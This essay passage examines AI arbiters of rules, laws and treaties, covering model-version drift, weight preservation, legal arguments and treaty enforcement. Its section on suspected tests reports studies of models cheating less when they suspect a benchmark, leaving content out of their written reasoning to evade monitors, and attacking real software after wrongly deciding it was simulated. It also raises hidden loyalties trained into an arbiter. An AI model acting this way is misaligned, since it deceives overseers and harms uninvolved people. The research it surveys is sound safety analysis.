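A briefing works only if the arbiter can relate the new facts to concepts it already has. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) examines what happens when it can't. An agent's ontology is its model of what exists. Suppose an agent uses classical physics and aims to keep a room at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. It then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects. Its predictions improve, but its goal may no longer refer to anything in its model. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, which the agent has to resolve before it can make plans.

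He proposes translating the goal. Let *O*₀ be the old model and *O*₁ the new one. The goal is a function *U* that gives each state in *O*₀ a value. If a map *φ* links each state in *O*₁ to its counterpart in *O*₀, the value of a new state *x* is

*U*(*φ*(*x*)),

or the value of its old counterpart. Where there is no single counterpart, the map can assign probabilities to several.

The difficulty is finding the right map. De Blanc looks for a pair of maps, one in each direction, that let each model predict the other's movements and sensor readings as closely as possible. He tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four places and wants to stand at the right-hand end. The agent then learns that the corridor has five places. His program matched the ends with the old ends, and the places next to them with the two old inner places. It divided the middle place about equally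 between those two inner places. The agent still goes to the right-hand end, which is surely what its designer wanted.

A goal can become ambiguous when the world changes. Suppose the designer had wanted the agent in the third place from the left, which was also the second from the right. In the longer corridor, these are different places. De Blanc's map gives the second place from the right full value and the third from the left only about half, so the agent goes to the second from the right. The original goal doesn't establish that this is correct. Similarly, the council's reasons for banning lorries could support different decisions when new machines appear.

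De Blanc describes his method as ad hoc and says it isn't practical for large models. A language model doesn't need such a rigid translation. It has many overlapping concepts and can describe how new ones relate to them, so the crisis would probably be less abrupt. But suppose that by 2066 parcels travel in swarms of insect-sized fliers, which link up to carry a load and then scatter. The arbiter would have to decide whether a swarm is more like a van or a flock of starlings, and in doing so it would extend the founders' concept, as people did with "mother".

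### Replacing the arbiter with a newer model

Institutions that use judge models often replace them when a newer version comes out. The newer version's training data covers more recent events, so nobody has to supply that information separately. Several studies from 2026 show how much verdicts can change when the model is replaced.

Guo (2026), in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, had twenty recent models review papers submitted to the ICLR 2027 machine-learning conference before the organizers had made their decisions. A rating of 3 or 4 out of 4 counted as support for acceptance. On the main sample of 24 papers, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, supported 82%, and Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, supported 12%. Human reviewers supported acceptance in 31% of their reviews. Of the 22 papers on which both versions gave usable reviews, 15 had support only from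 Opus 4.6, and none had support only from Opus 5.5. Running either version again changed the verdict on only one paper.

On 183 randomly drawn papers, the fall was smaller, at 52 percentage points. An earlier and a later version of Google's Gemini differed by 53 points on 60 papers. Not every upgrade had this effect. Every OpenAI model in the study supported between 0% and 29% of the main sample.

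The two Opus versions agreed much more about which papers were better than about how many were good enough. Their rankings of 57 papers correlated at 0.73, where 1 means the same order. Two runs of the same version correlated at 0.87 or 0.94. If a new arbiter keeps the order of the 1,000 objects in the row between a lorry and a toy car, but moves the cut-off from object 500 to object 700, it bans 200 objects that the old one allowed.

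Stating the standard in the instructions did not make the versions agree. When Guo told them that about 30% of submissions are accepted, Opus 4.6 supported accepting 92% and Opus 5.5 stayed at 12%. The models judged one paper at a time, so they had no direct way to keep to a quota. An arbiter that rules on cases as they arrive would have the same problem.

Some of the change may be an improvement, because Opus 5.5 found many more faults than Opus 4.6, almost as accurately. After the critiques were rewritten to remove scores and evaluative language, Opus 5.5's listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper and Opus 4.6's listed 12. Another model checked these points against 30 papers and found that the text supported 83% of Opus 5.5's and 87% of Opus 4.6's. Opus 5.5's stricter verdicts might follow the founders' wishes better if they wanted to keep out papers with serious faults, but it has drifted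 if they wanted to accept about a third of papers. We can't tell which is true from the change in the verdicts alone, since it would look the same either way.

Zhang and Yang describe three ways in which a new version can differ from an old one. They treat a judge's score for an object *x* as

*s*(*x*) = *g*(*w* · *z*(*x*) + *b*).

In the park, *z*(*x*) would be the judge's ratings of an object's danger, noise and so on. The weights *w* reflect how much each rating matters, *b* is an amount added for every object that makes the judge harsher or milder overall, and *g* converts the total into a score. If only *b* changes, the order of the objects stays the same and the town can correct for the shift by moving the cut-off. If *w* changes, the fast, silent cart and the slow, noisy mower may swap places, and no new cut-off can restore the old verdicts. If *g* becomes almost flat, nearly everything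 gets the same score.

In one comparison, three pairs of successive open models scored a fixed set of research proposals. The new Qwen model was mainly more lenient than its predecessor. The new Gemma model looked stricter on a small set of test proposals, but the difference shrank on the larger set and may have been due to chance. The new Mistral model gave 93% of the proposals the same score. It still wrote a specific explanation for each proposal, so someone who read only the explanations might not have noticed that its scores had mostly stopped distinguishing between proposals.

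If an institution had picked the top 30% of proposals each time, the upgrade would have changed 37% of its choices with Qwen, 39% with Gemma and 59% with Mistral. Some of these changes are probably ordinary variation between runs, and the Mistral figure depends heavily on how the software breaks the many ties. Zhang and Yang also gave the old and new versions of Qwen and Gemma identical facts, but this hardly narrowed the gap between versions. A town therefore can't count on a new arbiter to rule like the old one just because it has the same facts.

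Newer versions of an AI judge are not reliably stricter or more accurate. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay marking, all five version changes altered how severe the marks were, but in no consistent direction. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* compared successive releases of the MiniMax models on judging tasks and found no statistically significant gain in accuracy in any of nine comparisons.

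Zhang and Yang recommend testing a new version with about 200 calls on known cases before it judges anything important. The results would show whether to adjust the cut-off, judge everything again or reject the new version. The council's 300 recorded answers would suit this test well, but passing would show only that the versions agree on familiar cases.

### Keeping the old model running

An institution can avoid these changes by keeping the old model, but it would have to preserve the original software and hardware as well as the weights. The model's standing instructions, or system prompt, also matter. When Guo replaced the long default system prompt in Anthropic's coding program with a single line, Opus 4.6's support for the main sample fell from 82% to 57%, though none of Opus 5.5's ratings changed.

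Most institutions would also depend on the developer to keep the weights. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. That makes it possible to bring back an old model, but doesn't guarantee that anyone can use it. Anthropic still retires models because the cost of keeping them available grows roughly in proportion to their number.

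Anthropic made an exception for Claude Opus 3, which it retired in January 2026. According to its *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, paying users can still talk to the model and developers can request access, but the company isn't promising the same for every other model. A town with an arbiter built on another Claude model could therefore find in 2066 that the weights still existed but nobody was running them. The promise to keep the weights also lasts only as long as Anthropic does. A developer might have good reason to break such a promise if a model proved so dangerous that it would be reckless to keep a copy someone could steal.

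Users of OpenAI's GPT-4o have been asking for something similar. The company removed the model from ChatGPT in February 2026 and planned to end developers' access to its earliest version on October 23. *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (量子位, 2026) reports that one campaigner proposed that OpenAI adopt an archive policy and publish the weights of retired models. He compared this to keeping a finished dish without asking for the recipe. The weights would be enough for an institution that wanted the same verdicts from its arbiter, provided that it could also preserve the hardware and software needed to run them. Publication would free the institution from relying on one company, but anyone else could then study the arbiter and practise persuading it.

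### When the arbiter suspects a test

The founders would want to know in 2026 how their arbiter will rule in 2066, but they can only test it on cases they can imagine. Researchers could get a rough idea by training a model only on text from before a given year and then asking it about things that came later. For example, they could give a model trained on nothing written after 1890 two briefings on the airplane, one about flight and one about passenger traffic, and ask whether it was a vehicle. They could then compare the model's answers with how people came to use the word. That would test how well a fixed model can handle an unfamiliar world. It wouldn't show what a lawmaker in 1890 would have wanted, because people's use of a word can change for reasons that the lawmaker would have rejected.

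An advance test is weaker if the arbiter can tell that it is a test. *AGI and Lock-in* argues that examiners at least as capable as the arbiter would notice any clues that revealed the test and could remove them. It concedes that no examiner could reproduce some inputs, such as a history too long to simulate in practice. An arbiter that intended to misbehave could wait for such an input. The institution would then have to supervise the arbiter whenever one appeared, or inspect its internal workings for signs of the plan.

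Current models often consider whether they are being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, reports that in 96% of runs in an AISI trial, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. A model that considers this may not believe it or act on it, but a model may also suspect a test without writing that down. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the AISI findings, explains that recent models are better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when told to.

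A model's suspicion that it is being tested matters most if it changes what the model does. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, peralice (2026) gave two Claude models a task with a tempting but dishonest shortcut. Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying the task was part of a benchmark measuring behaviour. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the same line reduced the figure only from 57% to 53%. The work took a few days, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the result holds up, an obvious test would have revealed only about a fifth of Fable 5.2's cheating.

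Anthropic measured something related by examining its models' internal activity during safety audits. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that suspicion of a test appeared to shape a real choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. cheema criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of how that suspicion changed the model's behaviour. These studies concern conduct, and an arbiter would have less to gain from cheating, but it might still rule more literally or cautiously if it thought it was being tested.

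The opposite mistake, taking a real case for a test, could be worse. During an AISI security evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack the software of real people who had nothing to do with the task. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people, so asking for its judgment alone would not have revealed how it would act.

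A fresh copy of an arbiter would have more reason to make this mistake, because its knowledge would end in 2026 and a briefing about swarms of parcel-carrying insects would read like fiction. The founders could tell it to treat every case as real. Anthropic already asks Claude, in its written principles, to behave consistently whether or not it thinks it is being tested, but Fable 5.2's results suggest that such an instruction is not yet enough.

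## The case for and against handing decisions to AI arbiters today

Even if the town's arbiter passes every test of consistency and treats every case as real, the town still has to decide whether to let it decide cases. Lawyers disagree about this, partly because they have never agreed whether a perfectly consistent judge would be a good one.

### Why a town might want one

If wardens fine two families for pulling the same kind of trolley across the same lawn, both families should win their appeals or both should lose. With human judges, the result can depend on which judge hears the appeal, whereas GPT-5 applied the law identically in every run of the car-accident case.

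This kind of consistency can matter a great deal. Under New York law, judges deciding on bail may consider only the risk that a defendant will fail to return to court. Posner and Saran describe a 2018 study in which Kleinberg and colleagues gave a machine-learning model the same information as the judges, and it predicted that risk significantly better. Using the model in place of the judges could have cut jailing rates by 41.9% with no rise in crime, though this estimate relies on assumptions about what the jailed defendants would have done if released. Many judges had also weighed the seriousness of the crime, so some defendants were probably jailed for a reason the law did not allow.

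Cost matters too, because few people will hire a lawyer over a $40 parcel that landed in the pond. In *We Built Judge.AI. And You Should Buy It*, Gandall, Kieffaber and McLaren (2025) promote Arbitrus, an AI system for arbitration, in which the parties to a dispute agree to let a private decision-maker settle it instead of a court. They claim that it performs as well as human arbitrators and cuts the cost of a dispute from $100,000 to a flat $10,000. Gandall and McLaren run the company that sells Arbitrus, so they have a financial interest in these claims. In a footnote, they also price a smaller case before an efficient human arbitrator, who charges $10,500 for 21 hours of work, and say Arbitrus would do it for half. The saving therefore depends heavily on which human arbitrator they use for comparison. They tested Arbitrus on 100 hypothetical disputes and report no hallucinations (invented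 facts or citations) and two "ungrounded" sources. That would be a good record for a legal assistant, but it doesn't show that Arbitrus decided the disputes correctly.

The most ambitious argument for AI arbiters is that they would let people know in advance what the law requires. Kieffaber, in *Predictability, AI, and Judicial Futurism*, imagines a new country with human legislators and a single judge, a language model called Judge.AI. A citizen types in what she plans to do, and the model outputs whether it is legal. If she goes ahead and someone prosecutes her, the model gives the same answer in court. Kieffaber argues that textualists, who want judges to apply the words of a law as written, must welcome this because they ultimately value predictability.

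Kieffaber asks readers to assume that the machine works. With today's models, the delivery company could describe its drone in thirty different ways and use the one favorable advance ruling as protection. The town could prevent this by publishing each ruling and applying it to everyone who flies the same kind of drone, but that would recreate the case law that Kieffaber expects his machine to abolish. Arbitrus doesn't offer advance rulings. Its makers say that advising one side beforehand might break an American law against partial arbitrators.

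### When following the rule is the mistake

If a paramedic got a ticket for driving across a lawn to reach a child who had stopped breathing, hardly anyone would want a judge to uphold it. Aristotle argued that when a general rule goes wrong in a case the lawmaker did not foresee, the judge should decide as the lawmaker would have if present. He called this equity. The American legal realists of the early twentieth century argued that policy, morality and temperament influence judges all the time, even when their written opinions look strictly legal.

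For this reason, Posner and Saran doubt that GPT-4o was the better judge in their war-crimes experiment, even though it followed the law more closely than the federal judges did. Spamann and Klöhn had given the same case to 91 law students, and GPT-4o's decisions were much closer to the students' than to the judges'. Posner and Saran reason that if GPT-4o was the better judge, law students must also be better judges than professionals. They find that implausible and conclude that GPT-4o was probably worse.

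They also suggest that its literalism may come from judicial opinions. Judges tend to write as though the rules dictated the result, so a model that learns from their opinions may learn how judges justify their decisions rather than how they reach them. When Posner and Saran told GPT-4o to decide the sympathetic man's case as a legal realist would, it still upheld the conviction every time and used policy only to explain why the rule was good.

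The comparison with students is weaker than it looks. Students can be right about a particular case, and the judges had to decide this one within an hour. GPT-4o also resembled the students mainly in its verdicts. Its explanations never discussed policy, while 63% of the students' explanations and 16% of the judges' did. When Posner and Saran ran the experiment on newer models, Llama 4 Scout, unlike GPT-4o, was more lenient towards the sympathetic defendant.

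Defenders of AI judges can also question how human judges use their discretion. A judge who cancels the paramedic's ticket can explain why the rule should not apply, and a higher court can disagree. The judges in the war-crimes case favoured a likeable defendant without saying so, and nobody can appeal against an unstated reason. The bail judges are harder to assess because they may have been protecting the public from a foolish statute or overruling a legislature that had already considered the question.

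Whether to use an AI arbiter depends on how often a rule gives a bad result and how often judges misuse the power to correct it. Posner and Saran would let AI decide some low-stakes disputes, where people can apply the rule mechanically and broadly agree that they should, with human judges reviewing the results. They add that people should keep ultimate control because such agreement can collapse. They also see disagreement among judges as useful, because if one court reads a rule badly, another may read it differently, and a higher court can compare the two. A town with a single arbiter would have no second reading to alert it to the mistake.

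### Whether the stated reasons have to be the real ones

In a 2019 article, *Chief Justice Robots*, the American law professor Eugene Volokh proposed evaluating AI judges by the opinions they write. He thinks that once their legal arguments are persuasive enough, there will be little reason to prefer human judges for most legal questions. An AI judge would have to give reasons that support its result, but not explain how it reached it.

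Ebrahimi Afrouzi, in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, argues that predicting a judge's rulings is not enough to justify them. He imagines a Martian who knows the position of every particle and can therefore predict, word for word, what a human judge would write. He also imagines a "syntax monster" that makes the same perfect prediction from patterns in earlier texts. Either could replace the judge without changing any rulings. But if the monster orders Tom to pay Chris ten shillings and Tom asks why, the true answer is that certain letters tend to follow certain others. That explains the ruling but offers no justification for it.

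Ebrahimi Afrouzi thinks every AI that works by statistical correlation has the same problem, however accurate it becomes. It may attach an excellent opinion to its ruling, but the reasons in that opinion played no part in the decision against Tom. This wouldn't matter for an economic forecast, because nobody expects a forecast to justify anything.

Ebrahimi Afrouzi argues that many cases have no right outcome until a legal process settles one. In those cases, people can accept the outcome only if they can defend the process, and a process based on reasons is easier to defend than one based on correlations. The drone may well be such a case, which would give Tom a reason to care how the monster reached its ruling.

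An obvious objection is that human judges run on neurons, which don't understand debts either. He replies that neurons correspond to a computer's circuits, and that human reasoning arises from neurons without being reducible to them, whereas an algorithm is reducible to its circuits. This seems to be the weakest step in his argument, which depends on that difference, because he supports it mainly by citing a consensus about human minds. He also grants that a machine might understand its own judgments and even be conscious. If reasoning can arise from cells, he needs a further argument that it can't arise from calculations.

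Whether a model's stated reasons affect its verdict is partly a factual question. In the experiments by Batra and colleagues, models had often settled on a new answer before writing any reasons for it. An examiner can test a particular ruling by changing the facts it cites. If the arbiter says it is banning the drone because of the noise, the examiner can describe a silent drone and ask again. If the arbiter still bans the drone but gives a different reason, noise probably didn't decide the ruling. A company deciding whether to buy quieter drones would find a successful result useful, though Ebrahimi Afrouzi would presumably call even that a correlation.

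In an April 2026 lecture, University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports, Posner raised a similar worry. He said it isn't clear that the reasons a model gives are what motivate its decisions. He also pointed out that human judges work within a hierarchy of courts and respond to political and social pressure, which would be difficult to reproduce artificially. On a close call, he said, "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it."

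The remark makes most sense as a point about responsibility, since a coin is equally fair whoever flips it. People can question a judge, criticize her by name and sometimes campaign for her removal. The town can switch off a model, but the model has no career to lose, and the officials who installed it can blame it. A named person therefore has to answer for each ruling.

A ruling also needs authority, meaning that the losing side has a reason to obey it even if they think it's wrong. A definite verdict isn't enough to give a ruling authority. If it were, the even-number program would have authority too. Courts get their authority from the law, and arbitrators get theirs from the agreement of both sides. If the delivery company and the town agree to obey an AI arbiter, the company has little reason to complain that a machine decided, but the picnickers still can because they weren't part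 of the agreement.

### A hundred scattered errors or fifty alike

Suppose the town receives 1,000 appeals a year against park fines, each with a right answer. Human judges get 100 of them wrong, at random. An AI arbiter always wrongly treats mobility scooters as vehicles but decides every other appeal correctly. Scooter users bring 50 of the appeals, so the AI makes 50 errors, all against disabled visitors.

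The AI makes half as many errors as human judges in total, but ten times as many on appeals from scooter users. Human judges would wrongly reject about five of these 50 appeals, while the AI would reject all 50, so a scooter user who is fined every month would lose every appeal.

Other people can also exploit predictable errors in a way they can't exploit random ones. A company that patrols the park and keeps part of each fine would soon notice that the AI always upholds scooter fines. If the company issued more of them and the other 950 appeals stayed the same, the AI's error rate would pass 10% once scooter appeals made up 106 of the 1,056 total.

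But one correction can cure the AI's error. The town could add a line to the rules saying that mobility scooters are not vehicles, which should remove all 50 errors at once. No single instruction would remove the judges' 100. The town could have three judges vote on each appeal, and if their errors were independent, the majority would be wrong in

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8%

of cases. That makes 28 errors, fewer than the AI's 50, but requires three times as many judges. Three copies of the AI would still make 50.

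Somebody has to find the fault before it can be corrected. An auditor who rechecked 60 random appeals would see three scooter cases on average, and would have about a 95% chance of seeing at least one. But the auditor would miss the fault if they also thought scooters were vehicles.

The AI is preferable if an independent person checks its work, the town can change the rule quickly, and people can get their money back. Human judges are preferable if errors would cause permanent damage or harm a group that already struggles to get a hearing. On these numbers, the AI should probably handle park fines. It shouldn't handle evictions, because fifty families could lose their homes before anyone noticed a pattern in their cases.

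### What arbitrators are doing now

The best-known system on offer is much more modest than Judge.AI. The American Arbitration Association, a non-profit that administers private disputes, launched an AI arbitrator in November 2025. It handles only two-party construction disputes that an arbitrator can decide from documents, without a hearing. The association trained it on past construction awards, according to its *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025). Mondaq's *AI Arbitrators Have Now Arrived at Least in Some Cases* reports that there were more than 1,500 of these awards.

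The American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* describes a procedure in which both sides submit their evidence and arguments, then check the AI's summaries of them. The AI analyses the main issues and drafts an award. A human arbitrator reviews the draft, revises it if necessary and issues the final version. The parties never see the AI's analysis or its draft, so they can't tell how much the human changed.

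Under the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2025), the parties consent to the AI making a "preliminary decision", which a human reviews, validates and finalizes. The association says that a human always decides the case, but how much the human decides will depend on how carefully they review the AI's decision. Ebrahimi Afrouzi warns that an overworked reviewer may find it hard to resist approving what the AI has written.

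The association claims that the tool resolves disputes 20–25% faster and cuts costs by 35–45%. But Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) reports that the tool had not issued its first award as of March 2026, partly because both sides have to agree to use it, so these figures probably reflect testing more than finished disputes. They also don't measure whether the right side wins.

An arbitrator in Quebec apparently relied on AI without the parties' agreement. A care provider had claimed about 1.2 million Canadian dollars in back payments from a public health body. Its contract required notice of a disagreement within 90 days, but the notice came nearly three years late, and the arbitrator dismissed the claim. The legal authorities he added to those the parties supplied either did not exist or referred to unrelated cases. The Quebec Superior Court annulled his award on April 22, 2026.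 Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) calls this the first publicly reported annulment because of AI-generated reasoning.

The court annulled the award because the parties had chosen a particular person to decide, and the false authorities at the centre of the arbitrator's reasoning showed that he had given up part of that job. It did not find that he was wrong about the deadline. Arbitration Matters' *Québec* explains that a court hearing this kind of challenge can't review whether an arbitrator interpreted the law correctly. The court also did not forbid arbitrators to use AI. According to Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec*, the award might have survived if he had checked the sources himself or if the false ones had been a minor part of his reasoning.

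This is closer to Ebrahimi Afrouzi's view than to Volokh's, since the award failed because of how the arbitrator reached it, even though the result may have been right. But the court relied on what the parties had agreed, and that reasoning would support AI arbitration if they had chosen it. Arbitration Matters expects that parties who expressly asked an AI to decide would have very little room to challenge its award.

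Public judges have less freedom. The Canadian Judicial Council's guidelines forbid them to delegate decisions to computer programs. The Chartered Institute of Arbitrators, a professional body, similarly advises its members not to hand their decision-making powers to AI. Mondaq's *From Algorithms to Awards* describes a case in which a man named LaPaglia asked a federal court in California to set aside an award in his dispute with the company Valve, alleging that the arbitrator had used AI to draft it. The court dismissed the case on jurisdictional grounds without ruling on the use of AI. Ebrahimi Afrouzi notes that in many jurisdictions judges already copy some payment orders from software into their judgments.

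These limits work only if somebody notices a breach. The Quebec arbitrator's false citations exposed him, and Simson (2026), in *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions*, asks how anyone could detect a breach without such obvious mistakes. If models stop inventing cases, an arbitrator who signs whatever the AI produces will be much harder to catch.

### Who can change the arbiter after the parties agree

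The American Arbitration Association applies the rules in force when a case is filed, so a dispute filed in 2031 over a construction contract signed in 2026 would fall under the 2031 rules. Its *AI Led Rules, Forms, and Fees* says the association may refine these rules over time. The association also plans to extend its AI tool to other industries and larger claims, which may involve changing the model.

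Updating the model could matter more than any change in the rules. Guo found that a newer version of a model can reverse many of the old one's verdicts, so a builder could lose a claim in 2031 that the 2026 model would have allowed on the same contract and facts.

The arbitration body can replace the model or edit its instructions. If it rents the model from a developer, the developer can also withdraw it. Both may have an interest in the outcome, even without a bad motive. A large building company might bring an arbitration body dozens of cases, while a homeowner brings one, so the body could profit from a small shift in the builder's favour. Human arbitrators face the same temptation, but one arbitrator's bias affects only that arbitrator's cases, while a change to a shared model could affect every open case on the same day.

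The parties could protect themselves by naming the model version and its instructions in the contract, and attaching a few dozen decided cases on which any replacement must give the same verdicts. If the replacement failed, or if nobody still ran the original, either party could insist on a human arbitrator. Neither the parties nor the model's supplier should be able to approve a new model alone.

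### Conditions for handing over a decision

The rule should be settled, meaning that people who know it agree about most cases and agree that judges should apply it as written. A filing deadline usually meets this condition, but a requirement to charge a "fair rate" doesn't. The outcome should also be reversible, like a fine that a town can refund with interest and unlike months spent in jail.

The institution should measure invariance before the arbiter starts work and again whenever anyone changes the model or its instructions. The test cases should be as difficult as the cases the arbiter will hear. The institution also has to check that verdicts change when the relevant facts do, and it should publish both results.

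Once in use, the arbiter should judge several wordings of each case and refer the case to a person if the verdicts differ. If the verdicts differed in one case out of eight, people would hear 125 of the town's 1,000 appeals. Referral would not help the scooter users, though, because the AI would rule against them however their cases were worded.

Anyone judged by an AI arbiter needs a right of appeal to a person who considers the case afresh, preferably before reading the AI's opinion. Ebrahimi Afrouzi objects that everyone who loses would appeal because the AI's decision lacks a real rationale, so people would have to redo all its work. It seems unlikely that everyone would appeal a small fine, since many people who have clearly broken a rule would rather just pay.

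Too few appeals could be a bigger problem. If each of the 50 scooter users independently had a 10% chance of appealing, the chance that none would appeal would be only about 0.5%. If the forms were so tedious that each user had only a 1% chance of appealing, that figure would rise to about 60%, and the error could easily last another year. Appealing therefore has to be easy, and a named official should look for patterns in successful appeals and have the power to get the rule corrected.

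Under these conditions, the town could let an AI arbiter handle routine fines today. The drone case does not meet them, because nobody has settled how the rule applies to drones. The council could ban drones, allow them, or license ten flights a day, and the picnickers could vote for a different council if they disliked the result.

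## AI arbiters of constitutions, treaties and founding values

A newly elected council could reverse the previous council's decision about drones. People who write constitutions and treaties want their decisions to last longer, but their successors can change what a text means without changing its wording. The Fourteenth Amendment has guaranteed every person in the United States "the equal protection of the laws" since 1868. In 1896 the Supreme Court held that separate railway carriages for black and white passengers satisfied that guarantee, and in 1954 it held that separate schools did not.

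An AI arbiter that was never replaced could keep one interpretation in force indefinitely. With the Fourteenth Amendment, that might have done great harm. The Congress that proposed the amendment also allowed segregated schools in Washington, and lawyers still argue about whether its members thought the amendment prohibited such schools. An arbiter trained on those members' views might have upheld segregation in 1954, and could still do so today.

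It isn't clear how much the founders' deaths matter by themselves. *AGI and Lock-in* cites the economist Bryan Caplan, who argues that succession was by far the biggest cause of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. It also cites Anders Sandberg, whose analysis suggests that without ageing the average dictator would hold power only four years longer, apparently because most fall for other reasons. An arbiter could give the same reading for centuries, but this would matter only while people or machines with power kept obeying it.

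### What founders could gain

A government can jail its critics without repealing the right to free speech, by deciding that criticism threatens public order. An arbiter that knew what the founders meant by "public order" could rule against the government. *AGI and Lock-in* gives basic human rights as an example of what people might want to secure for a very long time, and adds that a society may need some stability to stop bad values from becoming permanent.

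A ban on weapons that could end civilization has to be even more dependable, because it must not fail even once. A ban with a 99% chance of holding each year has only a 37% chance of lasting a century. If the yearly chance is 99.99%, the ban has a 99% chance of lasting that long.

Rivals could also use an arbiter to make promises they would otherwise be tempted to break. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) calls a commitment credible when others believe whoever made it will follow through. Great powers find it difficult to make credible commitments because no higher authority can punish a breach.

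Fin Moorhouse works out what they might gain in Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026). Suppose the United States and China have an even chance of winning a decisive lead in AI. The winner would end up with 10,000 units of resources and the loser with 1. If each country values resources by their logarithm, so that going from 10 units to 100 is worth as much as going from 100 to 1,000, the gamble is worth

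½ log 10,000 + ½ log 1 = log 100.

Each country would therefore be as happy with a guaranteed 100 units as with the gamble, and an even split would give each 5,000. Both would prefer that split as long as neither had more than about a 92% chance of winning. The difficulty comes later, when one country realizes it is winning and would do better to break the agreement.

England once solved a smaller version of this problem. *The Enlightened Absolutists* retells Douglass North and Barry Weingast's account of how this happened. Before 1688, the Crown often broke the terms of its loans, so lenders charged it higher interest. Afterwards, major changes to taxes or loans needed Parliament's consent, and Parliament could credibly threaten to remove the monarch, so it was in the Crown's interest to keep its bargains. This arrangement works only while each side can hurt the other, and a decisive lead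 in AI would end that.

Moorhouse suggests that two countries could jointly build an impartial military force, run by AI systems bound to enforce an agreement between them. A human world police strong enough to do this would itself be worth seizing control of. Moorhouse thinks that jointly designed AI systems could in principle be tamper-proof, but is fairly unsure whether such a deal is possible. These systems would also make threats more credible. A system built to retaliate without hesitation would do so even if it had wrongly concluded that one side was cheating.

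### A weapons treaty between two rivals

Imagine that two rival countries, Arden and Belmar, sign a treaty banning "weapons of mass destruction, namely nuclear, chemical and biological weapons". According to the preamble, the treaty's purpose is to ensure that no weapon can kill a city's people in a day. The countries train an AI arbiter together, and each promises that its military AI systems will obey the arbiter's rulings.

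In *Treaty-Following AI*, Maas and Olasunkanmi (2025) propose military and civilian agents that would obey their own government except where an order would break a treaty. They think today's agents are too brittle for this. They mainly hope that building treaty limits into the agents would reduce the need for intrusive inspections, which have often caused arms-control agreements to fail because they expose military secrets.

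Belmar could compare a digital fingerprint of its copy of the arbiter with one of Arden's copy to check whether the two files were identical. But Arden's engineers might have trained a hidden loyalty into both. Training can also go wrong without sabotage, and *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) warns that existing methods sometimes fail to produce the intended behaviour. Belmar would therefore need to test the arbiter on agreed cases and inspect its internal workings. Maas and Olasunkanmi add that observers may struggle to tell whether an agent always follows the treaty or does so only while being watched.

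Belmar also has to know that the arbiter controls Arden's real forces. The philosopher William MacAskill, who wrote the Forethought essay about consulting the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton, says two countries would need to verify that all their military and law-enforcement AIs and robots were aligned with the treaty. Suppose Arden declares 1,000 military computing sites and cheats at ten of them. Inspectors who visit 50 at random have only about a 40% chance of finding any of the ten. They would have to visit about 260 for a 95% chance, and they would still miss any undeclared sites.

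*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that governments might spend billions of dollars to evade verification. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and Barnett (2026) propose tracking AI chips and verifying how countries use them. They believe their plan would be technically sufficient today, but that advances in AI could weaken it.

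Some software agreements avoid the need for trust. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) describes a way to enforce agreed limits on AI agents that buy services or exchange information, without either side inspecting the other's agent. The method suits agents whose actions all pass through a system that applies the limits, but a hidden missile battery can operate outside any such system.

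The two countries must also agree on which evidence the arbiter will accept, because either could try to deceive it. Maas and Olasunkanmi describe the Pravda network, a group of websites and accounts that published as many as 10,000 pro-Russian propaganda articles a day, probably to influence language models. In later tests, leading chatbots repeated false narratives at least 33% of the time. An arbiter that learned about troop movements from the open internet would be easy to deceive this way.

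### A weapon on nobody's list

Twenty years later, Arden builds a swarm of 100,000 palm-sized drones. Each carries a small charge of ordinary explosive and can find and kill one person. The swarm could kill everyone in a small city in a day, but it isn't a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon.

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969 sets out rules for interpreting treaties. An interpreter starts with the ordinary meaning of the words, in their context and in light of the treaty's object and purpose. The word "namely" suggests the list is complete, which would allow the swarm. The preamble supports a ban, and so does the principle of effectiveness, under which interpreters favour a reading that lets the treaty achieve its aims. The interpreter must also consider how the parties have behaved since signing. If both armies have flown swarms of 200 for years without complaint,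 they evidently didn't think the treaty banned small ones.

If the answer is still unclear, the interpreter can consult records of the negotiations. Records showing that Belmar proposed adding "or any weapon of similar effect" and Arden refused would be good evidence for Arden's reading, though Arden may have refused because of a different weapon.

*AGI and Lock-in* argues that a system enforcing a weapons ban needn't treat every edge case exactly as its creators would have, if it stops all the egregious uses and interferes with very few normal activities. That standard is reasonable for a single world authority, but rivals need a stricter one, because an edge case can change the balance of power between them. Allowing the swarm would give Arden a weapon that can destroy Belmar's capital, while banning it may leave Arden feeling that it has lost a right it never signed away.

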